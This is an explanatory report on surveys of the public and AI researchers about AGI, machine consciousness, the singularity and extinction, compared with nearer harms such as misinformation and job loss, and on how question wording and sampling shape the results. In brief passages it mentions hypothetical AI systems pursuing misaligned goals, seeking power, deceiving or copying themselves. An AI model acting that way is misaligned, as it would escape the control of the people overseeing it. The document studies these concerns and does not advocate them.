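# What the public and experts think about artificial general intelligence, machine consciousness and the singularity, compared with nearer AI risks

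## What the surveys ask about and how they measure concern

Surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) ask the public, and the people who build or study the technology, what they expect from it and what they fear. The fears fall roughly into two groups. Near-term harms come from AI in use now or soon, and include misinformation, job loss, bias, loss of privacy and criminal misuse. Long-term concerns are about machines that far outthink people, machines that might be conscious, and humans dying out or losing control of the world. Pollsters and academics have asked about both groups for years, and their results often seem to contradict each other, partly because of the vocabulary they use.

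### The ideas behind the long-term concerns

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work, but there is no agreed threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions. One of the looser ones, from OpenAI's founding charter, requires a system to do most economically valuable work at human level or above. A much stricter one requires it to equal the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

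AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to consider whether this is feasible, not whether employers would adopt it, and to leave aside work such as jury service that is meant to be done by a human. An older survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same term for something easier. According to Sarma and colleagues, it meant a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Because the definitions differ, the two surveys' forecast dates for HLMI are not comparable.

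The singularity, or intelligence explosion, is the claim that once AI does most of the research that improves AI, each better system will speed up work on the next. Grace and colleagues' AI Impacts survey described it to respondents as technological progress becoming more than ten times faster within five years. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth describes a more dramatic version that he associates with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, in which AI improves itself beyond human understanding and control. The survey's wording does not mention control, so a researcher could accept the argument and still expect very good results.

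Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed American adults and AI researchers in 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They asked about "subjective experience", which they defined for respondents as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view", including perceptions and feelings. That covers consciousness in the usual philosophical sense, and also sentience, the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Seth avoids the word "sentience" because some writers use it to mean only responsiveness to surroundings. If a questionnaire doesn't define "sentient AI", respondents could have either meaning in mind.

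In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, VanRullen (2025) argues that intelligence and consciousness are separate scales, though films and headlines tend to treat a conscious machine as a dangerous one. Intelligence is what a system can do, and consciousness is whether being that system feels like anything. If an engineer made an existing AI conscious without changing its abilities, it could perhaps suffer, but it could do no more damage than before. VanRullen also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who starts from a machine already known to be dangerous. If you have read a program's code and concluded that running it will destroy humanity, learning that it also produces consciousness should not change your forecast.

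VanRullen accepts that consciousness might affect the danger from AI in two ways. A conscious machine might be capable of empathy and so treat people better, though *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) raises the possibility that a conscious AI would become disillusioned with the people it served after long suffering or oppression for human benefit. Alternatively, the computations that produce consciousness might be necessary for very high intelligence, in which case the two would arrive together. Seth also thinks that intelligence and consciousness, though distinct concepts, may well depend on each other in practice.

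Survey respondents who say they are worried about conscious AI may be worried about what the machine will do to people or about how people will treat it. Dreksler and colleagues note this ambiguity in one of their own questions, which asked whether developers should start putting safeguards in place now but didn't specify what the risks were or who would bear them.

The last long-term concern is loss of human primacy, meaning that humans stop being the most capable beings or the ones in charge, whether or not anybody dies. This can be hard to separate from extinction in survey answers. The AI Impacts team asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so a single answer covers both extinction and a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything important. The Future of Life Institute used similarly broad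 wording in its March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, asking whether we should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" (quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?*).

### The near-term list, and the argument over "speculative"

Surveys also ask about more familiar harms. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude studies, names job displacement, privacy violations and loss of control as the main public worries. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about harms including deepfakes, manipulation of public opinion, engineered viruses, authoritarian surveillance, inequality and biased systems. British government statisticians have asked about personal data used without consent, cybercrime and worse customer service.

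"Loss of control" is a concern about both nearer and more distant AI risks. The review's examples of discomfort with autonomous or intrusive systems include smart locks and emotion-detecting devices, while the concern in the 2023 open letter was losing control of civilisation.

Many scholars describe the long-term risks as speculative. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) write that AI safety has put "existential, long-term and speculative risks" ahead of more immediate harms that fall unequally on different people. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) argue in *AI going rogue?* that speculation about extinction gets in the way of regulating present harms. Both papers reflect a broader view that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published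 by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect control over AI to stay mainly with people and organisations, and they think policy should follow from that.

Some writers object to the label "speculative risk". AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects both to making such risks a separate category and to giving that category low priority. Sarma and colleagues write that the timing of AGI is no longer just speculation but an active policy concern, and they point out that defence planners prepare for contingencies long before they agree on the odds. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is somewhere in between, since it takes long-term risks seriously but thinks AGI takes up too much of the debate.

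"Speculative" seems to be used in two ways. As a description of the evidence it is hard to fault, since nobody has observed an AI takeover and the argument for the risk rests on reasoning about future systems. As a judgment of how much attention the risk deserves, it assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend keeping the two apart, treating the judgment of a particular risk as a separate activity from the politics of risk. "Long-term" is milder but can also mislead. Sarma and colleagues note that some heads of leading AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years, and anyone who believes them would consider these concerns near-term.

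### Who answers, and what the numbers mean

A survey's accuracy depends partly on how it recruits respondents. In a probability-based panel, as Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* defines it, organisers recruit people by drawing addresses or telephone numbers at random from a list that covers most of the population. In an opt-in sample, people join through advertisements, reward sites or their own sign-up. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three probability-based panels with three opt-in samples, using the same questionnaire with 29,937 US adults in the summer of 2021. The probability-based panels differed from official statistics by 2.6 percentage points on average, and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*,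 argue that random recruitment no longer guarantees accuracy. They work for a firm that sells both kinds of survey, so their argument calls for some caution, though they have no obvious stake in favouring either method.

Every sample over-represents some groups, so pollsters weight the responses, counting some people's answers a little more and others' a little less until the sample resembles the population. *AI Toplines* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's poll of 1,007 likely voters, weighted responses by gender, race, education, age, 2024 presidential vote and whether people had passed attention checks. Weighting can correct only for characteristics that pollsters measured. An interviewee in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *When to quote survey results* recalls a survey of young adults in which the men seemed strangely urban, white and educated, until the client worked out that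 they had all come from online gaming.

The margin of error is how far chance alone could have moved a result, about three points either way for a random sample of a thousand people. When Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters which party would handle AI better, 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. The lead disappears if the Democrats' share is three points lower and the Republicans' three points higher, so the network reported no clear advantage. The margin covers only chance in who was sampled, not errors caused by confusing questions or by people who never replied.

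Those people matter a great deal in surveys of researchers, where the response rate (the share of invited people who take part) is low. AI Impacts got 15%. The University College London (UCL) team reports 7.6%, counting everyone who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts' *FAQ* puts the UCL rate at 4%, which matches the 4,260 responses the team kept out of 99,516 invitations. A low rate skews the results when the people who stay away think differently from those who answer, and there is at least one documented case of this. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the AI Impacts questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" point of view. If many researchers did likewise, the survey's estimates of catastrophe are too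 high, but the responses can't show how many did. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Müller (2025) reprint the invitation they sent to leading researchers ahead of a book due in 2014. It warned that the results would reflect researchers' real views only if nearly everybody replied, and neither of the big recent surveys comes close to that.

A median or a mean can reduce thousands of answers to one number. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is the ordinary average. If five people put the chance of disaster at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 50%, the median is 5% and the mean is 13.2%, because the one high answer raises the average. In the AI Impacts data, similarly, the median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is 5% and the mean is 9%. Many other questions use a rating scale,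 which is a short range of answers from, say, "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

### Five ways of measuring concern

Researchers measure how worried people are in five main ways. The *April 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), from the political news outlet Puck, is a typical example of the third.

| Method | Example | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | O'Donovan and colleagues: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | What comes to mind |
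| Rated list | Grace and colleagues: how much concern does each of eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years? | Severity |
| Forced choice or ranking | Puck: which one of sixteen issues is the biggest facing the country? | Priority |
| Probability estimate | Grace and colleagues: how likely are future AI advances to cause extinction or comparable disempowerment? | Likelihood |
| Policy preference | Dreksler and colleagues: should developers never choose to build AI with subjective experience? | Wish for action |

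An open question suggests no answers, so it measures salience, meaning how readily a worry comes to mind. The results also depend on how many answers people can give. O'Donovan and colleagues asked for one worry, so they did not record a respondent's second-greatest fear. AP-NORC's *2026*, a poll on government priorities, let people name up to five issues. Replies must then be sorted into categories. In the London survey, one researcher read a tenth of the replies and drew up 65 categories, which the team later reduced to 51.

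Respondents rating a list don't have to prioritize, so they can mark every item as extremely concerning. The ratings can also reflect more than severity. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a high score might mean that a scenario would be disastrous, that it is likely, or both.

The order of people's concerns can change a good deal when a survey makes them choose among risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th of 24 risks when the experts picked their top three concerns, and 20th when they rated severity. Part of that gap may come from who answered, because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but all of them chose from the full list.

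A probability looks like the most exact of the five measures, but in one way it is the least informative about concern. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may worry about it less than someone who puts it at 1%.

Policy questions show more directly what people want done, but often not why. AI Impacts asked whether society should give AI safety research more priority. Its examples included research on long-term existential risks and, in one version of the question, on bias in AI models, so respondents could have said yes out of concern about either.

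These methods have produced some very different results. In the London survey, 3.4% of AI researchers named existential risk unprompted, while in the AI Impacts survey, which asked a separate sample different questions, 38% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. In a single poll of 3,008 US voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, while 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

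## What people name when no list is given

The 3.4% figure for existential risk comes from an open question that University College London asked AI researchers between 20 June and 22 July 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed a random selection of researchers whose papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision or language processing had appeared on arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. ArXiv is a website where researchers post papers before journals review them. This broad sample included scientists who only apply AI tools and social scientists who study them. About three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and 81% were men.

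Of the 4,260 people whose questionnaires the team kept, 3,718 wrote a reply to "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team tried sorting the answers with software, found it unhelpful and sorted them by hand. One member, Ananya Karanam, did most of the sorting. She spent a summer reading the replies and acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories. Each answer could go into up to three categories. The percentages in the full list add up to about 137%, so the average answer went into about 1.4 categories. The table gives nine of the 51 categories.

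| Category | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing human labour |
| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair results from AI systems |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under human control |
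| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

No single worry dominates. Existential risk comes sixteenth in the full list, just behind the worry that AI is a "black box" whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Machine consciousness shares a category with superintelligence, and the sample answer for that category is about AGI, so probably fewer than 2% of researchers named conscious machines as their main worry.

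### How the sorting affects the ranking

Existential risk ranks low partly because the coders split long-term concerns among several categories. Alignment and control, existential risk, advanced AI and disempowerment add up to 10.4%, almost as much as malicious use, the top category. That total is an upper limit, because an answer about an uncontrollable AI wiping people out might have been counted in two categories.

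The overlap is probably small. Malicious use, misuse, overuse (3.3%) and uncritical use (3.0%) add up to 26.8%, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers fell into at least one of the four, so double counting accounts for only about two points. If the long-term categories overlap to a similar extent, a little under 10% of researchers gave an answer in at least one of them.

Merging only the long-term categories would be unfair, though, because the coders split other subjects too. Misinformation could include manipulation, fraud, low-quality AI content and the difficulty of telling machines from people, which would bring it to up to 13.4%. Worries about concentrated power, the profit motive and technology companies total 9.2%. With all of these merged, careless or harmful use comes first by a wide margin, misinformation comes second, and the long-term concerns are about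 level with corporate power. Fear of advanced AI can look marginal or fairly prominent depending on how the 3,718 answers are grouped, but under any of these groupings about nine in ten researchers named a different concern.

The boundaries between categories are also blurry. The paper's sample answer for misuse is about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds more like malicious use. Its sample answer for alignment and control, about trusting AI with high-stakes decisions, could refer to systems already in use. Karanam notes that few of the people who worried about misuse described a particular case, so the same word could have meant a plagiarised essay to one person and an engineered virus to another. The paper doesn't report how often a second coder agreed with the first, so it is hard to tell how much another reader's table would differ.

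### What a single answer leaves out

O'Donovan and colleagues take the results to mean that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. That may go too far, since 51% of respondents in the same survey agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, though the questionnaire did not define AGI. Those who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%), and much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%), but the great majority of those who agreed named something else. Many researchers seem to expect AGI and still worry more about what people will do with AI.

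Karanam writes that the survey suggests AI researchers are not concerned about the existential threat. The survey can't establish that, because it asked for only one worry and so measured which one came to mind first. If every respondent had considered misuse the greatest danger and extinction the second greatest, it would have recorded almost no concern about extinction.

This happened in the survey itself with the use of data without consent. When the team also showed researchers a list of possible negative effects of AI and asked them to select from it, this was among the three most popular choices, together with disinformation and cybercrime. Yet only 4.0% of the written answers were about privacy, and 1.1% about where training data comes from. AI Impacts avoids this problem by asking respondents to rate each harmful scenario separately.

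There is a similar gap for concentration of power, though the two figures come from different groups of people. It made up 3.9% of the written answers in the London survey, while in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 23.5% of experts put power centralization among their top three from a list of 24 risks. Letting people choose three risks produces higher percentages than letting them choose one, but random choices would have given each risk only 12.5%.

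### Worries of the public and of AI users

For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025. It put a similar open question to the 57% who rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high, asking for their main reason. The most common answer, from 27% of them, was that AI would erode human abilities and relationships, for example by making people lazy or less able to think critically. Smaller shares mentioned the effect on accurate information (18%), people's ability to control AI (17%), and crime and other harmful uses (11%).

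The 17% who mentioned control are about 10% of all US adults, since Pew didn't ask the other 43%. Pew illustrates this category with an answer from a man who thought society would be too slow to regulate the technology, so the 10% shouldn't be read as the share of Americans who fear a machine takeover. The erosion category may contain something close to a fear of losing human primacy. One teacher listed curiosity, critical thinking and creativity as human traits that AI "is slowly taking over from us". Among the London researchers, only 2.3% of answers were about people losing skills.

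Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on a much larger set of open answers, from interviews with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. A version of Claude conducted the interviews in December 2025 and asked whether AI could develop in ways contrary to the person's vision or values. People could raise any number of concerns, and raised 2.3 on average. The most common was unreliability (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%) and human autonomy (21.9%). Misinformation (13.6%) and malicious use (13.0%) were less common. Existential risk was the least common of the thirteen main concerns, at 6.7%.

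That result is evidence that long-term fears are not usually people's second worry. Respondents could give a second and third worry, but few mentioned existential risk, even though Anthropic's category also covers uncontrollable, superintelligent and misaligned AI, which the London coders divided among several headings. However, the respondents had all chosen to use Claude, and they had just described what they hoped AI would do for them, which may have kept their minds on everyday uses. Claude also sorted the answers. The autonomy category, which includes AI making decisions without oversight and humans becoming passive, may contain some fears about human primacy that a different coder would have counted as long-term.

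Small and unusual groups can give quite different answers. The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) asked students for their biggest concerns about the technology's future. A hand count found 13 answers about misuse and 9 about extinction, too few for the difference to mean much. One student's version of the singularity argument ended in "wildly superhuman AI systems that take over the world".

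### Naming the causes of extinction

Another kind of open question asks what might cause human extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group that tries to raise awareness of such threats, has asked Americans since December 2022 to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, most probable first. It counts the answers "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology".

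This reverses the London question, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable. The researchers were asked about AI and named a worry. The Observatory's respondents have to name causes of extinction, however unlikely they think it is, so even someone who finds the whole subject absurd can write "robots" on the third line.

In the Observatory's early surveys, about 7% of US respondents and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI, according to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that later ran its own version. The US share then rose to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, from 2026. The last rise, ten points between two samples of 300, is larger than chance would usually produce.

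The 34% figure is less trustworthy than the trend. The Existential Risk Observatory recruits through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. A reader of its first study warned that Prolific's members are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The Observatory doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful on its own. It suggests that faster AI progress and a summer of news about AI systems going rogue may explain the latest rise, but it hasn't tested this. If what comes to mind for researchers has changed at a similar speed, the London figures from mid-2024 are already out of date.

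The Observatory describes people as "aware" of the risk only if they name AI. Readers of *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, its report on the December 2025 survey, objected that people may know about the risk but consider other threats more likely. The author accepted the point but doubted that it mattered much, since few people have three other serious extinction worries.

Evidence from Britain suggests that the readers were right. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and weighted the results to match the population. Climate change appeared in 58% of lists, nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in 42%, pandemics in 37%, asteroids and other cosmic events in 25%, natural disasters in 10% and AI in 9%. Most respondents gave three answers,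 and someone who listed climate change, nuclear war and a pandemic had no space left for AI, however much they knew about it.

The limit of three may also explain why supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, even though the party's manifesto had not mentioned it. Rethink Priorities had no firm explanation, but pointed out that these voters were much less likely to mention climate change, which would leave them room for a less obvious answer.

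As in the London survey, the ranking depends on how the answers are grouped. Climate change is the single category of extinction cause that British respondents named most often. But when Rethink Priorities combined weapons of mass destruction with war in general, that category reached 75%, compared with 65% for climate change combined with other environmental problems. AI ranks well down the list either way.

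In Britain, people chose AI more often when they saw it on a list. In 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked a similar question but let respondents pick up to three causes from a list. About 17% chose robots or AI, nearly twice the share who named it unprompted a year later. YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen about two causes each on average, which should have made every percentage lower. Climate change was indeed lower, at 38% on the list compared with 58% on the open question, but AI was higher. Rethink Priorities offers two possible explanations. People may not think of AI spontaneously but find it plausible once somebody mentions it, or they may think of it and leave it out for fear of looking silly. In the second case, the open question would understate even how many people think of AI.

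### Why some people rejected the 2023 statement

Researchers can also use open questions to learn why people hold an opinion. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an initial survey of Americans by Rethink Priorities, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities then showed the statement to a new group of 1,101 people, asked them to explain their answers, and sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into categories. An explanation could fall into more than one category.

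| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities are more important | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it, often because it is not sentient | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

The statement's wording probably prompted some of the answers in the first row. It compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and many people objected to that comparison. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Others brought up climate change, which the statement leaves out. Younger respondents were more likely than older ones to point to other priorities (43.3% versus 27.8%). Someone who points to other priorities can still be quite worried about AI, so it would be a mistake to count all 342 people as unconcerned.

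Those who said "not yet" often thought existing AI was too weak to worry about. One complained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take down a text message. That reasoning was understandable in 2023, but it depends on how good AI is at the time, so people who gave it may well answer differently now. Those who were confident in human control tended to have a more lasting reason, the belief that a machine can only do what people program it to do.

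About 17 people gave reasons in the "not capable" group, and several argued that AI can't be dangerous because it has no consciousness or emotions. They assumed the same connection between consciousness and danger that VanRullen disputes, but used it to dismiss the danger.

Rethink Priorities cautions that people may not know what caused their opinions and may make up reasons afterwards. The reasons they give can also understate how common a belief is. The 23.4% who said AI would not cause extinction were about 80 people, or 7% of the full sample, but in another Rethink Priorities survey, where respondents gave a probability, 13% put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero.

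## Harms rated one by one from a list

People who would not bring up human extinction themselves may still say it worries them when a survey mentions it. Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 US adult citizens about possible effects of technology, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race on Earth. About twice as many were concerned about nearer harms: misinformation (84%), personal privacy (83%), children's development (79%), government surveillance (76%), radicalisation and extremism (75%), and political polarisation (74%).

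Only 14% were very concerned about extinction, while 26% were somewhat concerned and 45% were not very or not at all concerned. About 15% gave no opinion.

The extinction item is worded as "a technology", which could mean nuclear weapons or an engineered virus as well as AI. The other items are also about technology in general, and many respondents may have been thinking of their phones. In the same survey, 53% said social media had had a negative effect on society, compared with 43% for AI. YouGov found that fewer people worry about extinction than about everyday harms, but its results don't show how much of either worry is about AI.

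The items also describe harms of very different severity. Someone who thinks technology makes misinformation slightly worse can truthfully report concern about its effects, whereas the extinction item describes only the worst possible outcome. It would be fairer to compare extinction with something like the collapse of all trustworthy news.

Respondents can also say they are concerned about every harm without having to choose between them. The six percentages for nearer harms add up to 471, so the average American was concerned about 4.7 of the six. A government can learn little from a score of 84% about what people want it to deal with first.

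YouGov also reported results for people who had ever worked in the technology industry, a group that presumably includes salespeople as well as engineers. Their answers were close to everyone else's. Among them, 43% were concerned about technology ending the human race and 51% were not, while 86% were concerned about misinformation, 80% about privacy and 71% about surveillance. They were somewhat less worried than other people about technology's effect on attention spans (64% compared with 72%) and physical health (52% compared with 59%).

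At least 24% of Americans believe that technology is already more intelligent than people or is likely to become so, but are not concerned that technology will cause human extinction. In the full sample, 19% said that some technology is already more intelligent than people, and another 46% thought this likely to happen eventually. Subtracting the 41% who were concerned about extinction from this combined 65% gives the minimum of 24%. Among those who had worked in technology, the same calculation gives at least 31%.

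### The AI researchers' list

In autumn 2023, the AI Impacts survey asked 1,345 researchers how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, with four possible answers from "no concern" to "extreme concern". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published the final version of the results in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. The table follows their order, ranking scenarios by the share of researchers who answered "extreme concern". The last column also includes those who answered "substantial concern".

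| Place | Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| 2 | AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| 3 | Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| 4 | AI worsens economic inequality by favouring certain people | 71% |
| 5 | AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
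| 6 | Biased AI makes unjust situations worse | over 30% |
| 7 | A powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | over 30% |
| 8 | People spend more time with AI and less with each other | over 30% |
| 9 | Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
| 10 | AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce humans' role in decisions | over 30% |
| 11 | Near-full automation makes it hard to find meaning in life | over 30% |

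The two scenarios closest to loss of control are seventh and tenth. Grace and colleagues don't print percentages for them, but they report that six scenarios worried more than half of the researchers. Five of those six have published figures of 71% or more, so at most one of the two loss-of-control scenarios worried a majority. Each worried more than 30%.

A catastrophe ranks above a gradual loss of human primacy. The scenario in which machines take over decisions ranks second from bottom, and the one in which people lose their sense of purpose ranks last.

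Part of this ranking probably comes from how the scenarios are written. "AI makes it easy to spread false information" was already true when researchers read it. The scenarios in the bottom half mostly require something drastic, such as near-full automation or a very powerful AI with the wrong goals. This puts long-term concerns at a disadvantage on a list like this, even if researchers would consider the outcomes terrible.

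Job loss shows how much wording could matter, because the survey described this near-term harm in an extreme form. Grace and colleagues compare their 47% with three public polls from 2023. In a Gallup poll, 75% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. A Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of 2,068 registered voters found 68% concerned about mass unemployment, and a YouGov poll of 1,000 citizens found 50% concerned about the replacement of jobs. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents worry less about more extreme scenarios because they consider them less likely. That fits the low figure among researchers but not the Harris and YouGov results, since "mass unemployment" sounds worse than "replacement of jobs" but concerned 18 points more of the respondents. On misinformation, where the wordings are all fairly mild, the results are much closer together: about 80% in the Harris poll, 85% for deepfakes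 in the YouGov poll and 86% among the researchers.

Another part of the survey may help explain why the loss-of-control scenarios received low ratings. Researchers judged how likely it was that at least some of the best AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. According to the preprint by Grace and colleagues, 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. They considered taking actions to attain power the least likely trait, and it was the only one that the median researcher rated below an even chance. An AI with the wrong goals has to gain power before it can push humans aside. If many researchers doubted that step, their low rating of the scenario may reflect how unlikely they thought it was more than how bad they thought it would be.

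Researchers took the underlying problem more seriously when the survey described it alone. Separate questions summarised Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will do literally what people tell it to do, which may not be what they meant. In response, 41% called this a very important problem and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. This suggests that many researchers respect the argument, even though the harm ranked seventh out of eleven on the list. Most also considered the problem harder than others in AI, but they didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today.

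Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it left unclear what the imagined AI could do and when, and that such vague ideas distract attention from "mundane but much more urgent issues". Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. Van Erven's complaint about vagueness seems more justified for the questions on extinction, which specify no mechanism, than for the scenario list, which specifies a period of thirty years and badly set goals as the cause. His worry about distraction also fits poorly with the results, because the mundane issues ranked highest on this list.

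A list can still affect which harms people think of. Only 115 of the researchers added a scenario of their own under "other", and three quarters of them rated it a substantial or extreme concern. At least some of the remaining 1,230 probably had worries outside the list too, so most people seem to rate only the scenarios they are given.

These results all date from 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's launch. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but in October 2025 still described its results as forthcoming.

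### Separating how bad from how likely

A single concern rating mixes severity with likelihood, so *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked its 272 experts to distribute 100 points for each risk over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The experts answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, and after each round they could read each other's reasons and change their answers.

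An expert's points show both the mean severity of each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the probability the expert gives to a catastrophe, which is the number of points on level 5. Experts with the same mean can give different probabilities of catastrophe. An expert who puts all 100 points on level 3 has a mean of 3 and sees no chance of catastrophe, while one who puts 50 on level 1 and 50 on level 5 has the same mean but sees a 50% chance.

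These are the five risks with the highest mean severity if governments and companies carry on as they are:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Although the means are almost identical, experts saw a much larger chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities (AI that is good at things like deception, weapons design or copying itself) than from false information. They still expected false information to do considerable harm.

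AI misalignment, the risk of AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, is not in the top five by mean severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts' estimate of its chance of catastrophe fell by 8 percentage points to 9% in a second scenario, in which governments and companies take practical, affordable precautions. The original estimate was therefore about 17%. Misalignment ranks below false information on average harm but above it on the chance of catastrophe. If the AI Impacts researchers reasoned similarly, false information could top their list because it is nearly certain, and misalignment could come seventh because it might not happen.

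The evidence for that reversal is only suggestive. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed expertise in (125 people for misalignment and 71 for false information), and one group may be more pessimistic by temperament than the other. The uncertainty range for false information, 9% to 18%, includes the figure for misalignment. According to the study, people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than other experts.

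The threshold for "catastrophic" is also lower than it sounds. The team raised the financial threshold to $100 billion because, when it tested the questionnaire, it found that some AI-related risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. An expert could give a risk a high chance of catastrophe based on financial damage alone, so the 17% for misalignment is not an estimate of the chance that AI wipes people out.

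### Conscious machines and the line between human and machine

Machine consciousness hardly appears on these lists. Neither YouGov's list nor the eleven scenarios included it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* included an item on AI welfare, meaning the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient, and 48 of the experts said they knew the subject. The item received low severity ratings.

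The ratings for AI welfare mean very little, because the severity scale had no place for harm to an AI. Its ten areas of harm included physical injury, financial loss and violations of human rights. The research team told experts to use the column on human and civil rights and adjust it for AI systems, and several said their scores reflected uncertainty about how to do that. When considering who should be responsible for the risk, experts disagreed about whether the harm was to AI systems or to people. The team left AI welfare out of its main charts and cautioned readers not to conclude that experts consider it unimportant.

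In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 American adults in October 2025 how much they agreed with statements about the effects that using AI in science and technology will have. The percentages include everyone who at least somewhat agreed.

| AI will... | Agree |
|---|---|
| have harmful unintended consequences | 69.5% |
| allow humanity to push beyond its current limits | 65.9% |
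| make it too hard to tell the human from the non-human | 64.4% |
| cross boundaries that should never be crossed | 59.4% |
| have valuable unintended outcomes | 51.7% |
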